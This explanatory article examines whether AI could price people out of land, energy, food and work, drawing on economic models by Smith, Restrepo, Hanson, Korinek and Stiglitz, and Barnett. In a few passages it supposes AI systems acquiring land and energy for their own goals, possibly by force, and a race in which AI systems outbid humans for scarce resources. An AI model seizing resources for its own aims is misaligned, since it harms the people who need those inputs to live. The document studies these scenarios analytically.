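# Could AI displace human use of land, goods and labour?

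## How land, goods and labour move from one use to another

The computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems are housed in data centres, large buildings that occupy land, use electricity day and night, and take steel, transformers and electricians to build. People also need land, electricity, materials and workers for food, housing, heating and much else. A flat field near a power line can grow maize or hold a data centre, but not both. In Texas, where developers plan at least 248 data centres, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that farmers fear for their survival as they compete with data centres for land, water and electricity.

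Economics has a fairly standard explanation of what decides how a field is used. People disagree about whether AI, if it keeps improving, could take up so much land, power and labour that humans can no longer afford what they need. Much of that disagreement is about which parts of the standard explanation would still hold if AI were far more capable.

### The basic terms

An input is anything that production or consumption uses up or occupies, such as land, energy, materials or labour. AI capital means the chips, data centres, power plants and robots that run AI or act on its output. Human use means using an input to feed, house, supply or employ people, rather than to build or run AI capital.

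The opportunity cost of keeping an input in its present use is the value of the best alternative its owner gives up. The economist Henderson illustrates this with a student at a state college. Tuition costs the student $4,000 a year and the government adds a subsidy of $8,000, but the student also gives up a job that would have paid $20,000. The year therefore costs $32,000, most of it in lost wages that nobody bills the student for. Similarly, once a developer wants a farmer's field, keeping it in maize costs the farmer whatever the developer would have paid, even though nothing on the farm has changed.

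Conversion cost is the direct cost of moving an input to a new use: clearing a field, building on it, connecting it to the grid, obtaining permits or, for a worker, retraining. It excludes the price the buyer pays the owner.

A fixed input is one whose supply investment can raise only slowly or not at all. Land in a given place is the clearest example. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, adds energy connections, human attention and specialised computing capacity, all of which stay scarce while AI makes software, design and automated production cheaper. The owner of a fixed input can collect a scarcity rent, which is income that exists because nobody can supply more of that input. The paper also points out that cheaper software drives up land rents only if the savings become money that somebody then bids for land, a step that predictions about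 AI tend to skip. Rents could rise sharply or barely move, depending on who holds that money and what they want.

Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if one is worse at it. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, explains it with a master weaver and an apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master is better at every task, yet the apprentice winds the bobbins, because each hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom. To use invented numbers, suppose that in one hour the master can weave 4 yards of cloth or wind 20 bobbins, and the apprentice can weave 1 yard or wind 10 bobbins. The opportunity cost of a bobbin is then a fifth of a yard of cloth if the master winds it and a tenth of a yard if the apprentice does, so the workshop produces most when the apprentice winds.

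Comparative advantage can show which tasks people should do, but it does not determine their pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even with AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can replace human workers in every task), there might always be some task that people should do to maximise total output, but the market wage for that task could be too low to live on.

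### When an input changes use

Land, goods and labour move from human use to AI use through purchase when their value in AI use exceeds their value in human use by more than the cost of conversion.

A hypothetical acre earns $300 a year after expenses as farmland and would earn $3,000 a year as the site of a data centre. To compare these incomes with a one-off building cost, the owner has to convert each into a single sum. CropWatch's *Farmland Valuation* (2024), a University of Nebraska guide for landowners, gives the usual formula, which divides a yearly income that continues for ever by a rate of return. At a discount rate of 5% (the return the owner could earn elsewhere), the acre is worth $300 / 0.05 = $6,000 as a farm and $3,000 / 0.05 = $60,000 as a data centre site. The farm value is realistic, since the US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) puts average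 American cropland at $6,020 an acre. The $300 income is high, because average cropland rents for $160 an acre according to Powell of the Texas Farm Bureau.

The gain from conversion is $54,000. If clearing, building and connecting cost $40,000, the acre converts. If they cost $70,000, it stays a farm. The result can flip when any of the numbers moves:

| Case | Value farmed | Value in AI use | Gain | Conversion cost | Converts? |
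|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy site | $6,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Difficult site | $6,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Difficult site, better AI (yields $4,000 a year) | $6,000 | $80,000 | $74,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Difficult site, cheaper building | $6,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Easy site, dearer food (farm yields $1,100 a year) | $22,000 | $60,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 | No |
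| Easy site, discount rate of 10% | $3,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | $40,000 | No |

Progress in AI can affect two of these columns at once. More capable systems earn more from each acre, and robots that build cheaply would make it practical to build on difficult sites. But as farmland is converted to other uses, crops become scarcer and more expensive, which makes the remaining farmland harder to buy.

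The price of the land determines who gains from the conversion. On the easy site, a builder can pay up to $20,000 for the acre ($60,000 less the $40,000 of work), and the farmer needs at least $6,000, which leaves $14,000 to divide. Where thousands of similar acres are for sale, farmers compete with each other and the price stays near $6,000. Where only one acre lies beside a substation with spare capacity, builders compete for it and the owner can collect most of the $14,000 as scarcity rent. The acre converts in both cases. Powell notes that farmers who rent their land miss the gains from rising land values while still facing high land costs.

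Lubowski, Plantinga and Stavins (2007), in *What Drives Land-Use Change in the United States?*, tested a rule of this kind on how private landowners divided their land among six uses, including crops, forest and urban development, between 1982 and 1997. In their version, the owner picks the use with the highest annual return after subtracting the discount rate times the conversion cost. For the easy site, that gives $3,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $1,000, which is more than $300, and the break-even conversion cost is the same $54,000. They found that expected returns did influence owners' decisions, as did land quality and, in some cases, federal farm policy.

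They also list things this simple rule leaves out, including the value of waiting, which matters because building is hard to undo. Suppose the owner will learn in a year whether the acre's yield in AI use will be $5,500 or $500, with even odds. The average is still $3,000, so building today at $40,000 has an expected surplus of $14,000. But an owner who waits can build only if the yield turns out to be $5,500, and that option is worth about $30,500 today. A sensible owner would therefore keep farming for another year, although the basic rule favours building. Owners may also care about things other than income. An 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer refused $60,000 an acre because he did not want to see his farms destroyed, according to Ma (2026), in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*. Counting such attachments as part of the value in human use preserves the rule,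 but risks making it true by definition.

Goods and workers follow the same rule as land, but their conversion costs differ. A transformer that could supply a housing estate can often supply a data centre, so sending it to the higher bidder costs next to nothing. An electrician who wires houses may need some training and a move to another county to work on a data centre. If that costs $20,000 and the new job pays $15,000 a year more, the move pays for itself in sixteen months. In this case the worker is the input's owner and the wage is its price. The amount of land beside the substation is fixed, but factories can make more transformers and colleges can train more electricians, so pressure on other users of these inputs may ease after some years.

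### Why the highest bid need not meet the greatest need

"Value" in the conversion rule means monetary value, and a bid depends on the bidder's income as well as their need. Suppose the acre's crop keeps a family alive, and the family's whole income is $2,000 a year. They cannot bid more than that for the acre, however much they need it. A firm that wants the acre to run slightly better video filters, and expects to make $3,000 a year from it after conversion costs, will outbid them.

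Higher food prices likewise slow the conversion of farmland only if the people who need the food can pay them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet. Their need for food therefore adds little to what a farmer earns by growing it.

Conservation economists have argued over this problem for years, outside the context of AI. Keeping a tropical forest standing usually requires compensating people for the farming income they lose by not clearing it, and planners use this opportunity cost to estimate the price of conservation. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review defends the practice as a way to spend scarce money well. Foundations and development agencies gave an average of $206 million a year to conservation in the Amazon from 2007 to 2013, while forecasters put the gross value of Brazil's 2012–13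 soybean harvest at about $41 billion, so conservationists cannot hope to outbid soy growers. They also waste money if they pay for land that nobody would clear anyway, which critics say happened in Costa Rica when a government scheme paid owners of steep and remote forest. The article therefore recommends conserving forests with a moderate opportunity cost.

An opportunity cost can be low because the soil is unproductive or because the people who farm it are poor. Armstrong (2022), in *Global justice and the opportunity costs of conservation*, imagines a fund that pays farmers to leave their fields fallow. A farmer in the United States would have made $10,000 from the crop and a farmer in Sierra Leone $500, so a fund that replaces lost income pays the American twenty times as much for the same sacrifice. Gregersen, El Lakany and colleagues, in *Does the Opportunity Cost Approach Indicate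 the Real Cost of REDD+?*, a critique of plans to pay tropical countries for reducing deforestation, quote a reviewer's remark that "the poor need to be compensated a lot less because they are, well, poor." They add that market prices are a bad guide for families who farm mostly outside the market. If a family must clear a plot to survive next year, the payment that would make up for leaving it alone could be extremely high.

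In Madagascar, Poudyal, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?*, surveyed 453 households around protected rainforest where the rules forbid clearing land for crops. The median household's loss from the ban had a present value of $2,375. Spread over the years, that was 27% to 84% of annual income for a household in the middle of the income range, and more for poorer ones. More than half of the households entitled to compensation had received nothing, and the researchers argue that none had received enough.

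The researchers considered asking villagers what they would pay or what they would accept as payment. The second approach worked better because villagers regarded the forest as theirs by custom, and their incomes were so low that they could have offered very little. The sum a person names for something they need can therefore be much larger when they own it and can refuse to sell than when they have to buy it.

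Even an owner's asking price is an imperfect guide, because people with few alternatives accept little. Armstrong therefore compares four standards for compensation: what people would have earned, what they say they would accept, enough to keep them out of poverty, and enough to give them a standard of living equal to other people's. He prefers the last. One objection is that paying more per project would save fewer forests. Armstrong grants that urgency can sometimes excuse an unfair arrangement, but doubts that unfair projects keep public support for long. Both sides largely accept that a buyer with a fixed budget gets the most land where the present users can demand the least. This applies to data centre developers as well as conservation funds.

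### Who is bidding, and for what purpose

The example so far leaves out where the $3,000 that the acre earns in AI use comes from. The source matters a lot, and arguments about AI and resources often confuse three different situations.

A firm may buy land and power to sell AI services to human customers. The $3,000 then comes from customers who prefer the software or medical advice to anything else they could buy with the money. Converting the field shifts its use from some people to others. Poor people can lose from this, because the family that ate the crop may not be among the customers. But the process has a limit, because if the customers themselves become poorer, they buy fewer AI services and the firm can no longer pay as much for fields.

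That limit would weaken if the owners of AI capital stopped depending on the public. They might sell mainly to each other, or set AI to work on building more AI capital, and use the proceeds to outbid everyone else. Ordinary people's incomes could then fall without lowering the bids they compete against. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, expects land and energy to be the key constraints in the long run. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI could do all human work with fewer physical resources, the inputs that keep a worker alive would produce more by supporting AI labour instead.

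In both situations, people decide what the inputs are for. An AI system might instead acquire inputs for its own goals. If it paid for them, the conversion rule would apply to it as to any other buyer. If it took them by force, the calculation would no longer include the $6,000 that the farmer could have demanded.

Today's evidence comes mainly from firms with human customers. The companies behind today's data centres expect to sell computing and AI services to businesses and the public, and some of what they pay for land depends on revenue they hope for but do not yet have. A high offer for a Texas field therefore reflects a forecast of what people will spend on AI. It is much weaker evidence of what owners who no longer needed those customers, or an AI system with its own aims, would bid for the same field.

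## The view that limits on computing power keep people employed

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, there may never be enough computing power for it to do everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that most people could therefore still have well-paid work, much of it similar to the jobs of 2024. Many readers thought he was promising this outcome. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added an introduction stressing that he had only called this outcome possible, and that it depends on a limit that constrains AI but not people.

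### Smith's argument

Smith starts from comparative advantage. He argues that computing power limits AI just as working hours limit the master weaver, because only a finite amount of computing power is available at any moment, however fast the world builds chips.

In his example, a unit of computing power can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Smith says only that anything else the human did with the hour would be worth much less. If we assume that she would produce $20 as an engineer, there are two ways to divide the work:

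| Who sees the patient | Value of appointment | Value of engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $20 (human) | $1,020 |
| Human | $200 | $2,000 (AI) | $2,200 |

The AI is five times better as a doctor, but the owner of the computing power would lose $1,000 by using it for medicine, so the human keeps the job. Smith also thinks that her pay could rise a lot. He writes that if AI raised annual output per person to $10 million, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

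Readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that they were confusing the cost of producing computing power with its opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by not putting it to its most valuable use. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best. That spending raises the price of AI's most valuable uses, so using AI for anything else means giving up more. He concluded that AI's opportunity cost keeps growing "without limit", however little a chip costs to make.

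He is right that the opportunity cost cannot be zero while computing power is finite and somebody has a use for more of it. But the human doctor needs it to stay high. Suppose that so many AI engineers are at work that an extra hour of engineering loses value. A patient who wants the AI doctor must pay what the computing power could earn elsewhere, and will choose the human only if that is the better deal:

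| What the computing power earns elsewhere | Patient's gain from the AI doctor | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$1,000 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $100 |
| $500 | $500 | Nothing |

Below $800, the patient would prefer the AI even if the human worked for free, so the human would have to look for another kind of work. Smith's reply therefore holds only if the best uses of AI can absorb more and more computing power without losing much of their value.

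### Restrepo's model of wages

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models what happens to wages if computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since 2025.) The model assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that a finite amount of computing power can reproduce any work people do, though doing so may not be worthwhile. It also assumes that computing power is finite at any moment but grows without bound.

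He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Examples may include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

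Restrepo's first result is that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If engineering and medicine were both bottlenecks, and AI did the engineering while people did all the medicine, engineering would expand but medicine would not. Medicine would then hold back the whole economy, so it would become worthwhile to use AI there too. In Smith's example, by contrast, only the human works as a doctor. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage never required both trading partners to specialise, and that a large enough country makes both goods itself.

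Once AI does every kind of bottleneck work, a worker is equivalent to a certain quantity of computing power. Leaving supplementary work aside, and treating all workers as alike, his formula for output is

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to reproduce one worker's most demanding task, and A is the output from one more unit of computing power. Before AGI, computing power and people each needed the other. Now their contributions simply add up, and output is linear in both.

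In an invented economy of 100 workers, each unit of output requires one unit of farming and one of delivery. A worker can do one unit of either. An AI needs 2 units of computing power to replace a worker in farming and 5 in delivery. Before AGI, 50 people farm, 50 deliver, and output is 50. After AGI, producing one unit of output entirely with AI takes 2 + 5 = 7 units of computing power, so A is 1/7. The workers should all make deliveries, because each of them saves 5 units of computing power there and only 2 on a farm. Each earns the output that those 5 units could have produced, which is 5/7, or about 0.71.

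| Computing power | Output | Wage per worker | Share of output paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before AGI | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 34,500 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.4% |

Output grows tenfold between the last two rows, but wages do not change. This is Restrepo's main result, that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the computing power needed to replace the worker would cost, because otherwise AI would take it over.

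By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, and he cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Eight billion brains at the top of that range come to 8 × 10²⁷, which is eight million times today's computing capacity but only about one part in 10²⁶ of the eventual total. Brain estimates are a crude guide to how much computing power AI would need to do the same work, but on these numbers nearly all of the growth in computing power that would shrink labour's share lies ahead.

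The model supports Smith's claim that people can earn a wage however good AI gets. It gives less support to his hope for $2,000 appointments, because nobody would pay a human more than it costs to get the same service from AI. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology raises the output of both people and machines. The formula for that version implies that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. Smith's optimism about pay is therefore justified only if technology keeps improving and computing power stays scarce.

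The route to AGI also affects wages. Restrepo finds that if a lack of computing power holds automation back, total wages rise throughout and people move gradually out of the tasks that AI takes over. If software is the obstacle and computing power is plentiful, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a group's last protected task. Those workers lose the premium they earned for a skill that machines lacked, and their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. Smith draws a similar lesson from a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages fall suddenly but don't collapse completely.

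### Newman's objections to the logic

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the technology blogger Steve Newman argues that Smith's essay has several flaws. One concerns the quality of human work. He says patients will not want a human surgeon if AI surgeons succeed more often, and nobody will have a person drive a delivery van if AI drives much more safely.

A reader replied below the post that AI would be too expensive for such jobs because it is so capable. Smith's example already allows for poor quality, since the human appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's. But the reader's reply works only while computing power has much better uses, and it leaves out the other inputs a job requires. Suppose an AI surgeon performs an operation worth $5,000, using computing power that could earn $2,000 elsewhere. Its owner can pay up to $3,000 for an hour in the operating theatre. A human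 surgeon whose operation is worth $1,000 cannot pay more than $1,000, even working for nothing. The AI gets the theatre, which is also the efficient result, because giving it to the human would yield only $3,000 in total, $1,000 from surgery and $2,000 from other AI work. More generally, Newman doubts that anyone would give a job's inputs to a person if AI could make a better product from them.

His objection about overhead is that explaining a job to a person, agreeing a price and so on may take longer than having an AI do it. Smith's example leaves out this overhead, as does Restrepo's model, which adds a worker's output to the AI's. If briefing and checking a worker takes more computing power than the worker saves, hiring them is a loss at any wage, and the loss grows as the opportunity cost of computing power rises.

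Both objections challenge the logic of Smith's argument, because they describe cases where a person has a comparative advantage in a task but still cannot earn anything from it. However, they apply to some jobs much more than others. When a customer wants a haircut from a human, the barber needs little more than a chair and scissors, and no AI has to supervise. The objections would rule out all paid human work only if they held for every task, which Newman does not show.

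He also doubts that people could adapt fast enough as the available jobs changed, and Smith largely agrees. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until the rising opportunity cost of computing power makes human doctors worthwhile again. By then, the medical schools would have declined. That would be a serious problem during the transition, but it does not contradict the argument about where wages eventually settle.

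### AI-specific and shared limits

Newman's most important objection is that people can build more computing capacity. This challenges the assumption that the limit on AI will last and will be of the kind that keeps people employed, but it does not dispute Smith's reasoning from that assumption.

A limit is AI-specific if it restricts the amount of AI without also restricting what people can consume. A shortage of the machines that print circuits onto chips is an example, at least for a while, because people can't use those machines for food or heating. Energy is a shared limit because the same kilowatt-hour can run either a chip or a fridge. Using more energy for chips leaves less for fridges unless someone generates more.

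Suppose the human doctor in Smith's example needs $50 of food, housing and heating for every hour she works. If the number of chips is fixed and all of them already have power, their owners gain nothing by buying up the land and energy used to provide these things, and she can live well on her $200 an hour. But suppose the owners can always build more chips, and could use the same land and energy to produce AI services worth $600 after other costs. They will bid up to $600 for that land and energy, and her $200 will no longer pay for what she needs, even though her comparative advantage in seeing patients hasn't changed.

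Smith concedes this point. He had already written in 2024 that comparative advantage protects people only when the limit is specific to AI, and that a limit on energy is not. If making more computing power took only more energy, he wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI. He compares people in that situation to horses after the car arrived. He also mentions the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. His 2026 introduction goes further and calls the loss of land and energy the real economic danger of AI, ahead of the loss of jobs.

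Smith still hopes that the limit might be specific to AI because of Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much while factory costs have risen, so he infers that something other than energy must be limiting computing power, and that people could not consume this other input instead.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a published exchange of emails, Newman (2024) asked Smith why someone who cared only about material wealth would keep people alive when the same resources could go into more chip factories. For example, a farm robot could clear land for a factory, and the materials for a house could make more robots. Newman accepted that nobody can turn energy into computing power overnight, but he expected investment to remove the obstacle over a longer period. Smith answered that this "depends on technological considerations"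 and that he did not know. Newman added that the world could keep building factories even if each one cost more, or build the previous generation instead, and Smith agreed.

Rock's Law is weak support for a lasting limit specific to AI. It describes the cost of a chip factory, and a newer factory may make so much more computing power that each unit costs less. A factory is expensive because it takes a great deal of engineering, construction and equipment. A finished factory can't be turned into housing, but over a decade or two the engineers and builders could have worked on housing instead. Much of what looks like an AI-specific limit in the short run is therefore, in the long run, a limit on resources that could also be used to make other goods.

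The Econlib essay gives a different reason to expect AI to stay scarce. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the essay estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their components reach the size of single atoms. That would limit what one chip can do, but not how many chips people make. The essay says AI's need for land, capital and electricity will also help keep it scarce. By Smith's condition, the need for land and electricity should worry people, because they need both too.

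Restrepo's model cannot show whether the limit is specific to AI, because it leaves out land and any competition between households and data centres for energy. He sometimes treats computing power as a bundle that includes energy, so that machines can do physical work, but he assumes that computing power grows without taking resources from anyone. The model therefore shows what happens to wages if AI does not compete with people for the inputs they need to live.

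His finding that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI depends on this. To prove it, he imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. In a competitive market they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it, so AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

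He adds that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, even without counting income from computing power. But people who own only their labour could end up poorer. Suppose workers used to earn 40 and landowners 10. His result implies that the new total is at least 50, which would be true even if workers earned 5 and landowners 95.

### Smith's case for restricting data centres

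If there is no natural limit specific to AI, governments could create one. Smith told Newman that a single rule limiting how much energy goes to data centres would be enough. He also suggested nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with oil money. The two ended up agreeing that either a natural or a legal limit on AI would leave people with plenty of work, and that sharing out wealth would make jobs less necessary. Without a limit or shared wealth, they agreed, a large part of the population could become very poor, although Smith noted that this would also require AI to replace every human skill. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit.

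With this agreement, Newman gets much of what he wanted. He had complained that Smith began with a law of economics and ended by trusting governments not to let people starve, which might be justified but is "a very different argument".

Smith has since called more explicitly for restrictions, though he is cautious about their timing. In his 2026 introduction to the essay, he asks for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy that people need, but perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, published in August 2026, he wrote that the danger was people becoming too expensive to sustain. He supported limits in the long run, but argued that bans now would cut off the main source of American growth and put many people out of work.

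In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the only constraint on automation, total wages rise as computing power expands. A cap on data centres would then slow wage growth without protecting anyone's access to food or heating. A cap benefits workers as a group only if AI competes with them for land, energy or other shared inputs. Even then, limiting data centres' electricity might be too narrow, because chip factories and robots also need land, energy and materials, and could still compete with people for them.

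## The view that AI could price people out of land, energy and food

Workers in Restrepo's model keep their wages because computing power can grow without taking anything they need. Other economists find that if AI's growth is limited by an input in fixed supply, wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum food, shelter and energy a person needs to stay alive, even while total output reaches record levels.

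### From Hanson's model to a Malthusian race

The economist Robin Hanson presented an early version of this view in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He took a standard growth model and counted machines that can do human jobs as part of the labour supply. In his model, while such machines are too expensive to be worth building, ordinary computers help people produce more, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are worth building, investors keep adding them as long as their work covers their cost. People who do the same work can then earn no more than a machine costs to use, so wages fall with the price of computers.

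Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, which would cut a $40,000 wage to $1,250 within a decade. Annual growth in output would jump from 4.3% to 45%. He concluded that wages might well fall below what a person needs to live on, if machines need less. But people who kept a constant share of capital could become much richer. Wages could also keep rising with the economy if customers especially valued services that only humans can provide.

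In a more gradual version of the model, computers start with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them, but they can still take over quickly. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of people's advantage, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years.

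Hanson's model has no explicit fixed input, although he assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why a fixed input matters. When a machine worker joins the economy, wages fall and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. Investors respond by building more capital, and if they can build enough of it, wages recover. But if production also needs a fixed input, such as land or another natural resource, real wages do not fully recover, and the owners of that input collect the gains as rent. Even if workers' pay still buys as many manufactured goods, they can lose because competition for land makes housing more expensive.

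They also describe a Malthusian race between people and machines. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit how many people can survive. In this scenario, people don't or can't own the most advanced AI systems, which acquire resources for themselves. People and machines both use these resources to produce more of their own kind. The way people turn food and housing into more people has changed little over time, whereas the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

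At first, people would benefit from the race, because AI would make them more productive and households have little interest in many of the scarce materials it uses, such as silicon. But as AI multiplied, land and energy would become too expensive for people on ordinary incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the population could then shrink without starvation, because people might decide they could not afford the space and education for as many children.

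To prevent this, they consider creating a kind of human "reservation" by forbidding people to sell their land to AI systems and giving humans permanent rights to a flow of energy. The ban would be necessary because AI systems could earn more from the land and would offer tempting prices for it. The ban would work only if the AI systems respected property rights.

### Barnett's argument

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument does not require AI systems to own anything or have aims of their own. It is only about wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people may have income from investments, governments or charity.

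Barnett starts from a formula that economists often use for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, including both people and AI. K is capital, such as factories and roads. W is land, which can stand for any fixed input. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The wage is therefore a × Y / L and the rent on a unit of land is c × Y / W.

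Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, so landowners receive a tenth of all income. AI then multiplies the labour force by 100 and investors multiply capital by 100, but the amount of land stays the same. Output grows by a factor of 100^0.6 × 100^0.3 = 100^0.9, or about 63. A hundred times as many workers share the same fraction of 63 times as much output, so the wage falls to 63% of its old level. Land rent rises 63-fold.

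The fall in the wage is much larger if we measure it in land, by asking how many acres a year's pay could rent. Dividing the wage by the rent gives

(a / c) × (W / L)

Labour has grown 100-fold and land has not grown at all, so the wage measured in land falls to 1% of its old level. The level of technology cancels out, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. Technology that is 58% better would restore the wage measured in output, but workers still could not rent any more land:

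| | Before | After, same technology | After, technology 58% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Wage in output | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Land rent | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Wage in land | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Higher food yields still matter because people need food, not land. If farmers could grow 100 times as much on each acre, a worker could rent a hundredth of the land and eat as well as before. Better technology therefore protects workers' access to food only if some of it raises yields per acre.

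How close workers come to hunger also depends on their starting income. At the average American cropland rent of $160 an acre, someone who earns $48,000 could rent 300 acres for a year, or 3 acres after the change. The transport magazine Access (2007) reports a British farmer's calculation, from the days of horse-drawn transport, that five acres could feed six to eight people. At that yield, 3 acres would feed about four. Someone who earns $1,000 and faces the same rent could rent about 6 acres before the change but only 0.06 after it, less than a tenth of what one person needs. Both workers would be worse off than this suggests, because rent is only part of the cost of food and people also need land for housing. In this example, a hundredfold expansion of AI labour would push the poor below subsistence long before it did the same to the average American.

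In the short term, Barnett worries less about land than about AI labour multiplying faster than the capital it works with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take a great deal of planning and slow permitting. If labour grew 100-fold and capital did not grow, the wage would fall to 16% of its old level under the same formula.

Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI would also help to build infrastructure and speed up research. He thinks innovation, regulation, distrust of AI and a preference for human workers could each keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives. For these reasons, he puts the chance of a crash within 20 years at only 1 in 3. He is more pessimistic about the long run because he expects innovation to slow eventually, while land stays scarce.

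### The cost of keeping a worker

When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the shortage of labour would push wages up again. If AI can do the same work, this limit no longer holds, and wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett expects AI to produce more than people do for the same energy or less, because people get tired, lose concentration and did not evolve to be productive in a modern economy.

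The resources that keep a person alive could therefore support more labour if they went to AI. The British farmer calculated that an acre feeds about 1.4 people. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies roughly 100 watts, so the acre provides about 140 watts of food. If solar panels on the same acre averaged 10 watts per square metre over a full year, including nights, they would produce about 40,000 watts, almost 300 times as much. If each AI worker took 1,000 watts to run, the acre could support 40.

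The solar and AI figures are round assumptions, and energy alone does not decide who gets the acre. At an assumed price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the acre's electricity would sell for about $14,000 a year. If a maize crop sells for $800, the electricity is worth more than 17 times as much. But somebody has to pay for the panels, and only what is left after yearly costs can go towards the land:

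| Use of the acre | Sales | Yearly costs | Left to pay for land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | $800 | $500 | $300 |
| Solar, expensive panels | $14,000 | $14,000 | Nothing |
| Solar, panels at half the cost | $14,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

When panels are expensive, the acre stays a farm despite the huge difference in sales. But cheap robot labour would make panels cheaper to produce and install. If they cost half as much, a person who needs five-sevenths of an acre for food would have to pay $5,000 a year for the land, compared with about $200 when the competing use was maize.

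Solar panels also work in deserts, where crops do not grow. Developers would have little reason to pay $7,000 for farmland as long as they could put panels on cheap desert land and transmit the power. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only a small fraction of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and that AI might find ways around one shortage after another. The upkeep argument would threaten food supplies in general only if AI expanded until the land people do not need was scarce too.

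### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual historical example of workers who could no longer earn their keep. At first, new machines created more work for them. *learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that after the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still had to carry people and goods to and from the stations. Across England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

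The number of horses in the United States also kept rising. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* puts the total, including ponies and mules, at 8.27 million in 1870 and 21.5 million in 1900. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, shows the collapse that followed:

| Year | US horses and mules | Source |
|---|---|---|
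| 1870 | 8.3 million | Kentucky Equine Research |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | Kentucky Equine Research |
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | Csorba |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | Csorba |
| 1958 | Under 3.4 million | Csorba |

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* (The Geography of Transport Systems). Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

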